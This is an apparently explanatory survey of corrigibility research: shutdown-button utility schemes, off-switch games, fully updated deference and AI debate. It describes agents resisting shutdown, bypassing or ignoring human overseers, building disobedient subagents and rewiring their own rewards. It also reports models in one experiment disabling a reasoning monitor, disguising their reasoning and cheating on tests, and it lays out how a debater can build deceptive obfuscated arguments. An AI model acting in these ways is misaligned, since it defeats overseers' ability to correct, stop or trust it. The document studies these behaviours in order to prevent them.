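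Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested subtracting slightly less than the whole second term. Suppose the 2015 correction subtracted 99.9% of the expected value of shutdown. In the construction example, the software that ignores the button would then be worth 100.01 − 1,000 if somebody pressed the button, and the obedient software would still be worth 100. The agent would choose the obedient software whenever the chance of a press was above one in 100,000. But it would no longer be exactly indifferent, so if it expected shutdown to score well, it would have a slight reason to cause one. They wrote only that the agent would "likely" still behave as their theorem describes.

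Other methods in the paper tie the reward to something the agent can't influence. One bases it on what would have happened if the robot had checked everybody's ID. This solves the wristband problem, but Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that it doesn't help if people want actual control over the agent, which is the purpose of a shutdown button. Another counts drinks only for people the staff happen to check. The robot can't rule out a check on anyone, so it does best to judge everyone's age honestly. None of the methods deals with subagents. Armstrong and O'Rourke hoped that later research would go beyond indifference to agents that actively help people correct them.

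Koen Holtman followed *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) with *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), which proposes a safety layer for agents whose utility function people will need to revise. The layer adds a term to the agent's utility that cancels the expected effect of a revision. This suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate the revisions, which corresponds to the second and third requirements. Holtman did not claim to eliminate every danger from human error. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto objects that the method is limited in much the same way as safe interruptibility, which works only if the agent's model of the world leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signal.

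### What indifference leaves out

Carey and Everitt (2023) explained in *Human Control* that compensation removes an agent's incentive to control the instruction it receives. But it gives the agent no incentive to preserve equipment that matters only during a shutdown, to make sure people give the right instruction, or to avoid building subagents that ignore the instruction. They also found that no existing algorithm met all of the 2015 criteria.

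They did prove that indifference works under certain conditions. One is that the agent, while pursuing its normal goal as if nobody will press the button, never does anything that would make it unable to shut down later, such as building disobedient subagents. The theorem therefore assumes the fourth requirement instead of proving that the agent meets it.

They thought more highly of causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent scores each plan twice, once as if an outside force had kept the button from being pressed and once as if an outside force had pressed it, and adds the results:

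E[*N* | do(no press)] + E[*S* | do(press)]

The word *do* marks an imagined intervention. This avoids both of the 2015 failures. In the construction example, the obedient software scores 100 + 0 and the other software scores 100.01 − 1,000,000, so the agent chooses the obedient one. The coin-toss failure no longer occurs because the agent treats the button's state as set from outside, much as Soares and colleagues had suggested.

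The formula falls short of the fifth requirement because it gives shutdown a fixed weight, so the agent will sacrifice some *N* to prepare for a press even when one is extremely unlikely. The agent also has no incentive to keep people properly informed. The wiki page *utility indifference* raises another worry about a related proposal by Taylor and Chris Olah. An agent that ignores the real connection between the button and everything else might assign almost no probability to the world it is actually in.

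Carey and Everitt replaced the 2015 list with three conditions on behaviour:

1. The agent shuts down whenever someone tells it to.
2. It ensures that its user asks for shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse.
3. Shutting it down does no harm on balance.

An agent that satisfies all three conditions benefits its user, but it may still manipulate people in other ways. For instance, it could cure cancer while talking its user into giving it more computing power. Carey and Everitt's algorithm imposes the conditions as constraints, and applying it directly requires the user's true utility function. They conceded that anyone who had that function could simply build an agent to maximise it.

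### Paying the agent before it acts

Hudson wanted a method that would work for nearly any goal without making the agent worse at its task. Some alternatives can reduce performance, including Thornley's agents, which compare only histories of equal length. *Corrigibility Transformation* first lets the agent refuse shutdown without losing any reward, so the agent has no reason to give up reward to prevent a shutdown request in some other way. Hudson then changes the reward so that the agent has no reason to refuse either.

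In the example, an agent must cross a tile to reach its target. The tile sometimes triggers a shutdown request, unless the agent has first made a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the agent's score, the detour subtracts 1, and the tile triggers a request half the time. The transformed goal scores each route by what it would be worth if the agent refused shutdown, whether or not the agent does refuse, and adds a small bonus, here 0.1, for accepting.

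| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Block requests first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Block requests first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown if the tile signals it. It receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, and it doesn't value later rewards, so shutdown doesn't reduce its reward. Like utility indifference, the method compensates the agent for what it would lose by shutting down, but it doesn't subtract the value of shutdown, so the agent can't raise its reward by making a shutdown go badly.

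Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if the goal were certain to survive every authorised update. His main theorem is that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until the first update request, the agent performs as well as under the original goal. The theorem assumes that the original goal places no intrinsic value on the agent keeping that goal. The performance claim also assumes, roughly, that an action has the same effects whatever the agent's goal. Hudson expects that when this second assumption fails in practice, the difference will favour corrigible agents, because people are more likely to cooperate with them.

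If blocking an update doesn't reduce the agent's reward, the agent has no strict reason not to block it, so designers must ensure that disrupting the update channel reduces the reward at least slightly. The agent might also disable the channel by accident. The reward for each action is normally calculated as though the agent will refuse updates, so the agent gets no credit for preparations that help only after a shutdown, and the drones in the earlier example could still crash.

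Hudson claims to meet every requirement except the fourth, which needs an extension. The extended version also lets the agent refuse updates to its subagents, and penalises any action on a known list of actions that create incorrigible subagents. The penalty would easily outweigh the 0.01 advantage of the software that ignores the button, but the agent would still choose that software if the list omitted it. Hudson doesn't say how to draw up a complete list, but suggests that for now it could include actions such as training a neural network on an incorrigible goal. The extended theorem also guarantees no loss of performance, but only as measured by a goal that includes the penalty. The agent does lose some performance on the original goal.

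In the August 2026 version of the paper, Hudson tests the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in a prompt. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating. They were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it showed that they meant to cheat. When the prompt told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated in about 92% of cases, as expected, because the method changes only how an agent responds to shutdown. The experiment shows that models can follow a description of the transformed goal, but Hudson has not yet tested whether a language model trained on that goal would behave the same way.

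### Five goals in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starts with a proof that a single stream of rewards is not enough. The proof concerns environments with three features:

- Shutting down brings a reward of zero for ever.
- A rewiring action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward.
- Some states that people consider catastrophic still bring a positive reward.

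Suppose the largest genuine reward is 1 per step, the constant is 3 and γ is 0.9. Earning genuine rewards is then worth at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, rewiring is worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30 and shutting down is worth 0. The agent will rewire its rewards if it can, and otherwise it will keep running. It will also go through a catastrophe to reach a large enough reward. Nayebi concludes that no agent maximising a single stream of rewards can satisfy all five requirements across this class of environments.

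The proof rules out less than it seems to. A reward of zero for shutting down is a fixed reward, and Soares and colleagues had already shown in 2015 why fixed rewards fail. The proof also assumes an agent that adds up future rewards, so it doesn't apply to Hudson's agent, which ignores them.

Nayebi's alternative scores the agent on five things in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights ensure that no gain on the task can justify acting without approval, lying or causing irreversible effects. For example, if the task score runs from −1 to 1 and any irreversible effect takes off a full point, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 achieve this. Waiting for approval scores 1 and acting without it scores −1, so waiting gains 2 × 7 = 14. The most the agent could lose on truthfulness,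 side effects and the task by waiting is 8 + 3 + 2 = 13, so it always waits.

Nayebi proves that in a single-step game, the best policy for such an agent is to wait for approval, tell the truth and leave the switch alone. This makes the first requirement stricter, since the agent must ask before it acts and not merely stop when told to. It also narrows the fifth, because the agent can pursue its task only with permission. The five scores still add up to a single number, so separating the goals doesn't by itself escape the earlier proof. The agent waits because the largest score rewards waiting, and the single-step game contains no rewiring action.

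The guarantee is weaker over many steps. Choosing the right weights is enough only if the discount factor γ is below one third, which makes a reward ten steps away count for less than 1/59,000 of an immediate one. For more patient agents, Nayebi relies on clipping rewards to limit their size. Errors in the scores or in the agent's planning also matter more as the number of steps grows. With γ at 0.25, the bound on the probability of failure multiplies the error by about 350,000 over ten steps, so the bound is useful only if the error is tiny.

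Nayebi meets the fourth requirement by definition, because the action that creates a subagent also gives it the same five scores. If an attacker can alter the agent, no general procedure can decide whether the altered version will ever misbehave, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Nayebi regards the remaining difficulty, measuring the scores accurately, as an ordinary machine-learning problem. Existing measures of truthfulness and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but agents that use tools for hours will need richer training data.

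### Patches and replacements

Armstrong and O'Rourke's extra reward, Holtman's added term and Taylor's causal indifference patch utility indifference by changing how the agent values shutdown while keeping the scheme's purpose. Hudson's transformation is more radical but is still best seen as a patch, because it too compensates the agent for what it would lose by shutting down. Safe interruptibility and Nayebi's five scores are new schemes with weaker claims. Safe interruptibility covers learners that can't modify themselves, and Nayebi's scores cover agents that ask permission before they act.

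Of these proposals, only Taylor's gives an agent a reason to build obedient subagents without relying on a list of forbidden actions or a rule about what subagents inherit. It does this by letting the agent give up some of its normal goal, which the fifth requirement forbids. Soares and colleagues suspected in 2015 that the fourth and fifth requirements conflict, and none of the later repairs satisfies both as originally written.

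## The off-switch game: a result limited to humans who choose well enough

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues tried to give a robot its own reason to keep its off switch working, instead of compensating it for shutting down. Their robot's goal is the human's utility, but it is unsure what that utility is. It can therefore treat a human reaching for the switch as evidence that its plan is bad for the human, and it gains nothing by carrying out a bad plan.

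The four researchers, including Stuart Russell, worked at the University of California, Berkeley. Their game is a simple case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework they had published the same year, in which a human and a robot share a utility function that only the human knows. Researchers now usually call such models assistance games.

### Why the robot waits

The robot has a plan worth *U* to the human, where *U* may be positive or negative. The human knows *U* but can't write it down for the robot. The robot moves first. It can carry out the plan at once, for instance after disabling the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the plan and wait for the human to decide whether to allow it.

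| | Human chooses to switch the robot off | Human chooses to let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Robot waits | 0 | *U* |
| Robot acts at once | *U* | *U* |
| Robot switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth *U*. A perfectly rational human allows every plan worth 0 or more and stops every plan worth less. With such a human, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad (Theorem 1).

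*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Russell's 2019 book. An AI assistant called Rob must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice will say yes 60% of the time, and the booking will then be worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Now suppose the range is −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90% sure Alice wants the hotel. Booking without asking is then worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob still asks but gains only 0.5 by doing so.

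Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers what a decision-maker can expect to achieve. The robot learns from the human's choice whether *U* is above or below zero, but only if it sees the choice as depending on *U*. If it treats the switch as going off at random, waiting gives it a mixture of *U* and 0, which on average can't beat the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken that case to the indifference results of 2015, where the robot at best had no preference about its switch.

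### Humans who make mistakes

Theorem 1 assumes a human who never makes a mistake, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called a strong assumption. They proved that if the robot is certain of *U*, the human's utility, waiting for the human to decide is its best choice only if the human is rational. Their example was a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They concluded that a robot has an incentive to defer if it is uncertain what the human wants and can assume that the human is good at choosing accordingly. Because they stated this condition when they published the result, they had nothing to retract when critics later described robots that bypass unreliable humans.

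To see how the condition works, suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability *p*, which is at least one half, and −10 otherwise. The human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad.

- Acting at once is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.
- Waiting is worth 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10(*p* − *e*).
- The incentive to wait is the difference, Δ = 10(1 − *p* − *e*).

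A robot that is 95% sure of its plan will therefore bypass a human who errs more than 5% of the time. If the human errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 8.5 and acting is worth 9. Since 1 − *p* is the robot's own chance of being wrong, the robot bypasses the human when it estimates that the human is more likely to be wrong than it is. If both estimates are correct, the human is better off being bypassed.

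The robot bypasses the human only if the plan looks good on average. Suppose the bad outcome is worth −1,000 instead of −10. A robot that is 95% sure the plan is good then expects −40.5 from acting without permission, so it never bypasses the human. It waits for the human's decision if the human errs less than about 16% of the time, and otherwise switches itself off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a different model of error, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake:

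π(*U*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

The human is perfect when β is 0 and comes closer to tossing a coin as β grows. With β at 5, the human wrongly stops a plan worth 10 about 12% of the time and a plan worth 1 about 45% of the time. Theorem 2 gives the robot's incentive when its belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

Here π′(*U*) is how quickly the human's chance of approving rises as the plan improves, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first part is what the robot gains from the human's knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if the overruling happened at random. For a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 10 and a perfect human, Δ is 2.42 − 1.59 = 0.83. Halving the standard deviation reduces Δ to about 0.04. If the human decides by tossing a coin, the first part is zero and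 Δ is −5.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that bell-curve beliefs and this model of error are both unnatural in many settings. They replaced the error-prone human with a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function. Their model covers every pattern of mistakes, because a human with only two options can err only by picking the worse one with some probability. The robot then needs only five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each case. With the numbers from the example above, their formula gives 10(*p* − *e*) for waiting, as before.

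Their version also separates two kinds of mistake. An operator who approves every good plan and a few bad ones gives the robot no reason to avoid asking, because asking can only remove bad plans. But if an overcautious operator stops every bad plan and also stops good plans with probability *e*, the robot in the example bypasses the operator once *e* exceeds 5.3%.

Neth found that even rarer mistakes can make it better for a robot not to ask. In the second version of the hotel example, Rob should book without asking if Alice's answer misleads him more than about 1.2% of the time. The cause could be a noisy microphone, or Alice could be lying or deceiving herself. For any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot should go ahead without asking. Neth says the original result assumes perfect access to Alice's preferences, which is true of Theorem 1 but not of Theorem 2. Neth's new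 contribution is an error rate that stays the same however much is at stake, whereas in the 2016 model people seldom get important decisions wrong.

Rob could also listen to Alice and then ignore her. At an error rate of 2%, deferring to her is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book regardless of what she said. The theorem about free information guarantees that Rob has no reason to avoid hearing from Alice, but not that he will obey her.

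Designers could strengthen the robot's incentive to wait by making it very unsure of what its owner wants, but this would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a designer who sells robots to customers with varied tastes, each of whom can give the robot a rough idea of what they want. A robot that gives this information too little weight stays too uncertain, and the loss to its owner grows as it has more actions to choose from. The robot does best when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants, which requires the designer to get its beliefs right.

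### A robot with the wrong model

Ryan Carey, who later wrote *Human Control* with Everitt, was a researcher at MIRI when he wrote *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). The paper examines what happens when a system's designers make a mistake. In Carey's game, the system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which, and the human can advise the system what to do. In 10% of games, the programmers have made a sign error that causes the system to count the −50 as +54.

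A system with the error assigns the risky action a value of at least 2, so it takes that action whatever the human advises. The disaster happens in 5% of games, and the loss from it, averaged over all games, is 2.5. The human can't offset that loss, because the other games are worth at most 2 each.

Carey then added a shutdown command and tried several ways to make the system obey it. Together, four of the resulting scenarios violate the first four of the 2015 requirements.

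| Design | What happens | Requirement it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The system decides for itself whether to obey | A faulty system ignores the command | Shut down when told to |
| The system must obey, but can take a route where no command can reach it | A faulty system takes that route | Don't prevent the press; build only obedient subagents |
| As above, with a large reward for shutdown | A working system shuts itself down too, and achieves nothing | Don't cause the press |
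| As above, with a reward equal to what the system would expect after reaching the button | The system avoids the button for any slight gain | Don't prevent the press; build only obedient subagents |

Forced obedience works if the system cannot bypass the button. The human can tell the system to take the safe action and then tell it to shut down. A working system earns 1 and a faulty one shuts down and earns 0, for an average of 0.9. The last design in the table, a simple form of utility indifference, also works if avoiding the button leaves the system slightly worse off. But Carey thought it just as realistic that the system could reuse the button's parts and end up slightly better off.

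Carey acknowledged that none of this contradicts Theorem 1, which assumes that the robot reasons correctly from the evidence. A robot with a sign error does not. He objected that a shutdown button is supposed to work when everything else has failed. To rely on the theorem, programmers would need a system that is uncertain about everything that could matter, and he considered exact reasoning over so many possibilities intractable. The approximations they would use instead could also contain mistakes.

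Smitha Milli and three of the game's authors had already proposed a check for faulty models in 2017. The robot obeys the human for a trial period, then tests how well its model predicts the orders it received. If the predictions are poor, it defers to the human from then on. Carey replied with the example of a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and treats them as a single action. It sees the human choose that action every time, so it predicts the orders perfectly, and it starts performing the bad action when the trial ends.

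Carey preferred a small shutdown module whose code people could verify and which would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. The system should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL, so he was asking for an addition to the framework, not rejecting it.

### Learning first and deferring never

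Another objection concerns what an uncertain robot does after it has learned all it can. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* considers an AI whose makers ask it to shut down because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. The AI may do better by watching people until it learns the goal and then pursuing it on its own.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had pointed to a similar possibility in their conclusion. In their game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. They wrote that if it had others, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the earlier example, a robot that is 95% sure of its plan expects 9.5 − 10*e* from waiting. If it could disable the switch and find out for certain whether the plan was good, without any penalty, it would expect 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. So it would do better without the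 switch unless the human never made mistakes.

If the robot learns the right goal, people may have little to complain about. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates what happens if it doesn't, using an AI that is certain people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer rushes to the off switch, and the AI concludes that blue was wrong. But by its own standards, its best response is to resist being switched off, find out which of the other two products people want, and fill the universe with that product.

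The same post includes an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, which had raised the objection. Russell thought the objection misunderstood the proposal. He argued that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero at the start. If they had ruled out the true goal but left in one that was only 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

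He also argued that staying on to observe is an action the robot can propose. The robot should ask first unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless, since it might use scarce resources or block a railway line while it observes. He saw nothing to worry about if observing is harmless.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI can stop deferring to people without being certain. It stops once it expects to lose more than it gains by looking for more evidence, and because it can predict this, it has a reason to defend itself beforehand. He expected any learning rule that people can now write down to settle on goals so far from human values that pursuing them would destroy everything people care about. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to shut down, but that AI still wouldn't accept shutdown. If the rule had an error, people would be unable to correct the AI it produced.

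According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is over whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell is right that uncertainty alone does not lead to the paperclip disaster, which also requires a badly chosen starting belief. But programmers can make that mistake, and Carey's complaint covers it too. Russell's argument about asking before observing also depends on the off-switch game, so it holds only if the human chooses well enough.

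Yudkowsky and Russell also disagreed about whether anyone could build such an AI. Modern systems learn by trial and error to score well on a target that programmers can compute, and Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how to make one pursue a goal in the outside world, even making paperclips. Russell answered that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people program directly, as the game-playing system AlphaZero does with its search procedure. He added that a method for learning human values is progress even if it leaves work to do, just as an algorithm for square roots is better than a guess.

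### Later versions of the game

Work on assistance games continued during these arguments. Filan (2021) interviewed Hadfield-Menell about using them to define precisely when AI systems should defer to people. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, cites a 2020 paper in which Shah and colleagues argued that assistance games are better than training methods that first learn a reward from human feedback and then optimise it. An assistant that learns and acts at the same time can ask questions when the answers would be useful.

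Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the game's main results require that asking the human doesn't lower the payoff. If each question lowers the payoff by 1 in the earlier example, a robot should consult even a perfect human only while it is less than 90% sure of its plan. In a game with many rounds, a human who rejects one plan also switches off a robot that might have proposed a better one in the next round, so the robot has a reason to stay on. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "stop" removes that reason, provided the human uses the two answers correctly.

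Neth questioned whether an AI system would always choose to learn. The theorem about free information applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may refuse information because it could be misleading. So may an agent that suspects its own updating is unreliable, and exact updating is in general too demanding for computers. Neth argued that proving AI systems will defer takes strong assumptions that real systems may not satisfy, while weaker assumptions fit more systems but prove little. Neth thought these criticisms were compatible with teaching AI systems what people want as they go along, and asked for firmer foundations.

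Garber and colleagues, who include Russell, found a case where the robot bypasses a human who never errs. The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. In their version, published in 2025, the human and the AI each know something that the other doesn't. A user asks an AI assistant to delete some files, and the assistant writes code for the job. The user's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The code is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. The payoffs for running it are:

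| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 should agree, because it is worth 2. The average over both users is 1. The assistant can do better by running old-version code without asking, which is worth 1 on average, and asking only about new-version code, which is worth 2.5, for an overall average of 1.75. This works partly because a user who is asked knows that the code is for the new version.

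Giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks if the user can see only the first digit of the version number. If the user can see the whole number, the best plan is to run one type of code without asking, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33. Letting the assistant send a limited message beforehand can also make it defer less often. The original result, that always deferring is among the best plans, still holds if the user knows everything the assistant knows or if the assistant can pass on everything it has seen.

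Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant that avoids shutdown to follow the best plan could do harm. That plan gives the user the highest payoff by definition, but the payoffs in such a model may leave out things people care about. They left for later work games in which feedback is costly, play lasts for several rounds, the two players have different payoffs, or the human makes mistakes.

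## Debate: the obfuscated arguments that its own researchers could not answer

The off-switch game works only if the human can judge the robot's plans well enough. Debate is a training method meant to help people judge plans and answers they couldn't assess unaided. Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in May 2018. One of them, Paul Christiano, then worked with Beth Barnes, also at OpenAI, to test it on people. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* a dishonest strategy that they did not know how to counter.

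### The game proposed in 2018

Two AI systems, which can be copies of one model, each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks the one that said "the most useful true thing". Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. After training, the model can answer questions directly, without a debate.

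Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that might change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of argument rather than comparing the beaches, weather and cost of every destination, and a debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses.

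One line of argument can be enough because each debater chooses the attack most likely to succeed. If a strong opponent can't find a fault in the answer "Alaska", there probably isn't one. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on more continuations than anyone could examine, but a beginner who can only count the final score learns something about that move by watching two strong players finish a game.

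The scheme therefore depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this was true in a given setting, and they ran a small one without language. The judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. Two players who could see the whole digit then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and on 74.4% when it didn't. Both players were search programs with full access to the judge, so the experiment showed that honesty can have an advantage, but not that human judges would reward it.

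### What a fast judge can learn from perfect debaters

Irving and colleagues also had a mathematical reason for hope. They replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, *n*. For a question 100 symbols long, a program that needs *n*² steps takes 10,000, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes more than 10³⁰, which is too many to run in practice.

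Complexity theory sorts questions into classes by the resources it takes to answer them. Three classes matter here:

- P contains the questions that a polynomial-time program can answer by itself.
- NP contains the questions for which it can check a "yes" if somebody supplies the evidence. Finding a factor of a very large number may be hopeless, but checking one takes a single division.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is who wins a board game with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly.

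A judge working alone can settle questions in P. With one AI system supplying answers and evidence, the judge can settle questions in NP. Irving and colleagues proved that if two systems debate and both play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE. Each of these classes contains the one before it, and most researchers believe each is larger than the last.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 8 primes up to 20, but suppose Alice claims there are 9. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and answers 5 up to 10 and 4 above it. The true figures are 4 and 4, so Bob challenges the first half. Alice now says there are 3 primes up to 5 and 2 from 6 to 10. Only 7 is prime in the second group, so Bob challenges that figure. They carry on until Alice has to claim that a single number, such as 9, is prime, and the judge checks it. Each round halves the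 range, so the same game over a billion numbers takes only about 30 rounds.

Bob wins because he always knows which half contains the lie, which the proof guarantees by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect trainable systems to answer everything in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano later described the hope that a trained model might have clever shortcuts for problems far too large for people to work through, and that a debate would let it spell out only the parts of its reasoning that the judge needed to check.

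### Tests on people

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Barnes, Christiano and Irving tried debate with people in every role. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* that the debaters stood in for highly capable AI systems, so they had to know more than the judges. The debaters argued about problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, which take careful thought but little calculation. One problem is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.) One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

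The first debates were free exchanges of short messages, and they didn't work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team then began a cycle of running debates, looking for the trick that had let the liar win, and changing the rules to stop it.

Early on, a liar could evade a question by ignoring it, pretending not to understand it or asking another one in return. Barnes and colleagues therefore made both debaters set out a few short claims and object to each other's. The debate then moved to one disputed claim, then to a disputed part of that claim, and so on until the judge had only a very small question to decide.

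Breaking arguments into small pieces made ambiguity worse. In one debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but that doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. When a step was challenged, the liar used whichever meaning supported it.

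The remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent saved just after the ambiguous statement, before the opponent knew where the debate would go. The copy has to choose a meaning, and the honest debater can then attack the step that this meaning makes false. Human debaters can't be copied, so in one version for them, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead. In theory, cross-examination extends the questions a judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have a checkable proof, even if that proof is exponentially long and no judge could read it.

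Some debates also kept returning to the same question. When the debater who picked the next claim to examine was chosen at random, a liar could raise that question again on each of its turns, and the judge never reached a claim simple enough to settle. The team therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next claim. Barnes explained to Filan in a 2021 interview that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can keep giving up points until the judge sees it, and then wins back more than it gave up, whereas a liar attacking a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake.

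Barnes and Christiano had to change how they scored probabilities. If the honest probability of a claim is 98% and a liar says 99.99%, the liar looks better informed whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time. They switched to a score that rewards accurate probabilities on average, so the liar loses more from its rare mistakes than it gains from its many small wins. They also began screening judges, accepting people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges were attentive but not experts.

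In August 2020, a public call, *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, asked outsiders to try to break the debate protocol and offered $30 an hour to anyone willing to train as an honest debater.

### How to build an argument that nobody can fault

Most of these fixes help an honest debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is, but the team had already met a case in which the honest debater didn't know. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She believed that without friction neither could, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. As the liar, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

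The perpetual motion argument might have persuaded a judge on its own. But Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to rule on one small claim, because they doubted that weighing two large arguments against each other would work in fields the judge didn't understand.

A year later, Barnes and Christiano had a general recipe for such arguments. The debater starts with an answer, which may be false, and looks for a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim must also be substantial enough to support the answer if assumed. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and uses the same recipe to defend each step.

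Formal logic shows why this works. Suppose the answer F is false, and A is a statement that neither debater can settle. The liar asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F isn't true. If A is false, the first is false, and the second counts as true in logic because its condition never holds. Both debaters know that one assertion is false, but neither knows which. The liar then defends each assertion with another pair, built around a new statement that neither debater can settle. Now one of four assertions is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and the honest debater can say only that each has a 1-in-1,024 chance of being wrong.

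The dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw in its argument is either, which protects it. If it did know, its opponent might know too, since the two can be copies of the same model. Cross-examination doesn't help much, because a debater that doesn't know which step is wrong can answer every question consistently.

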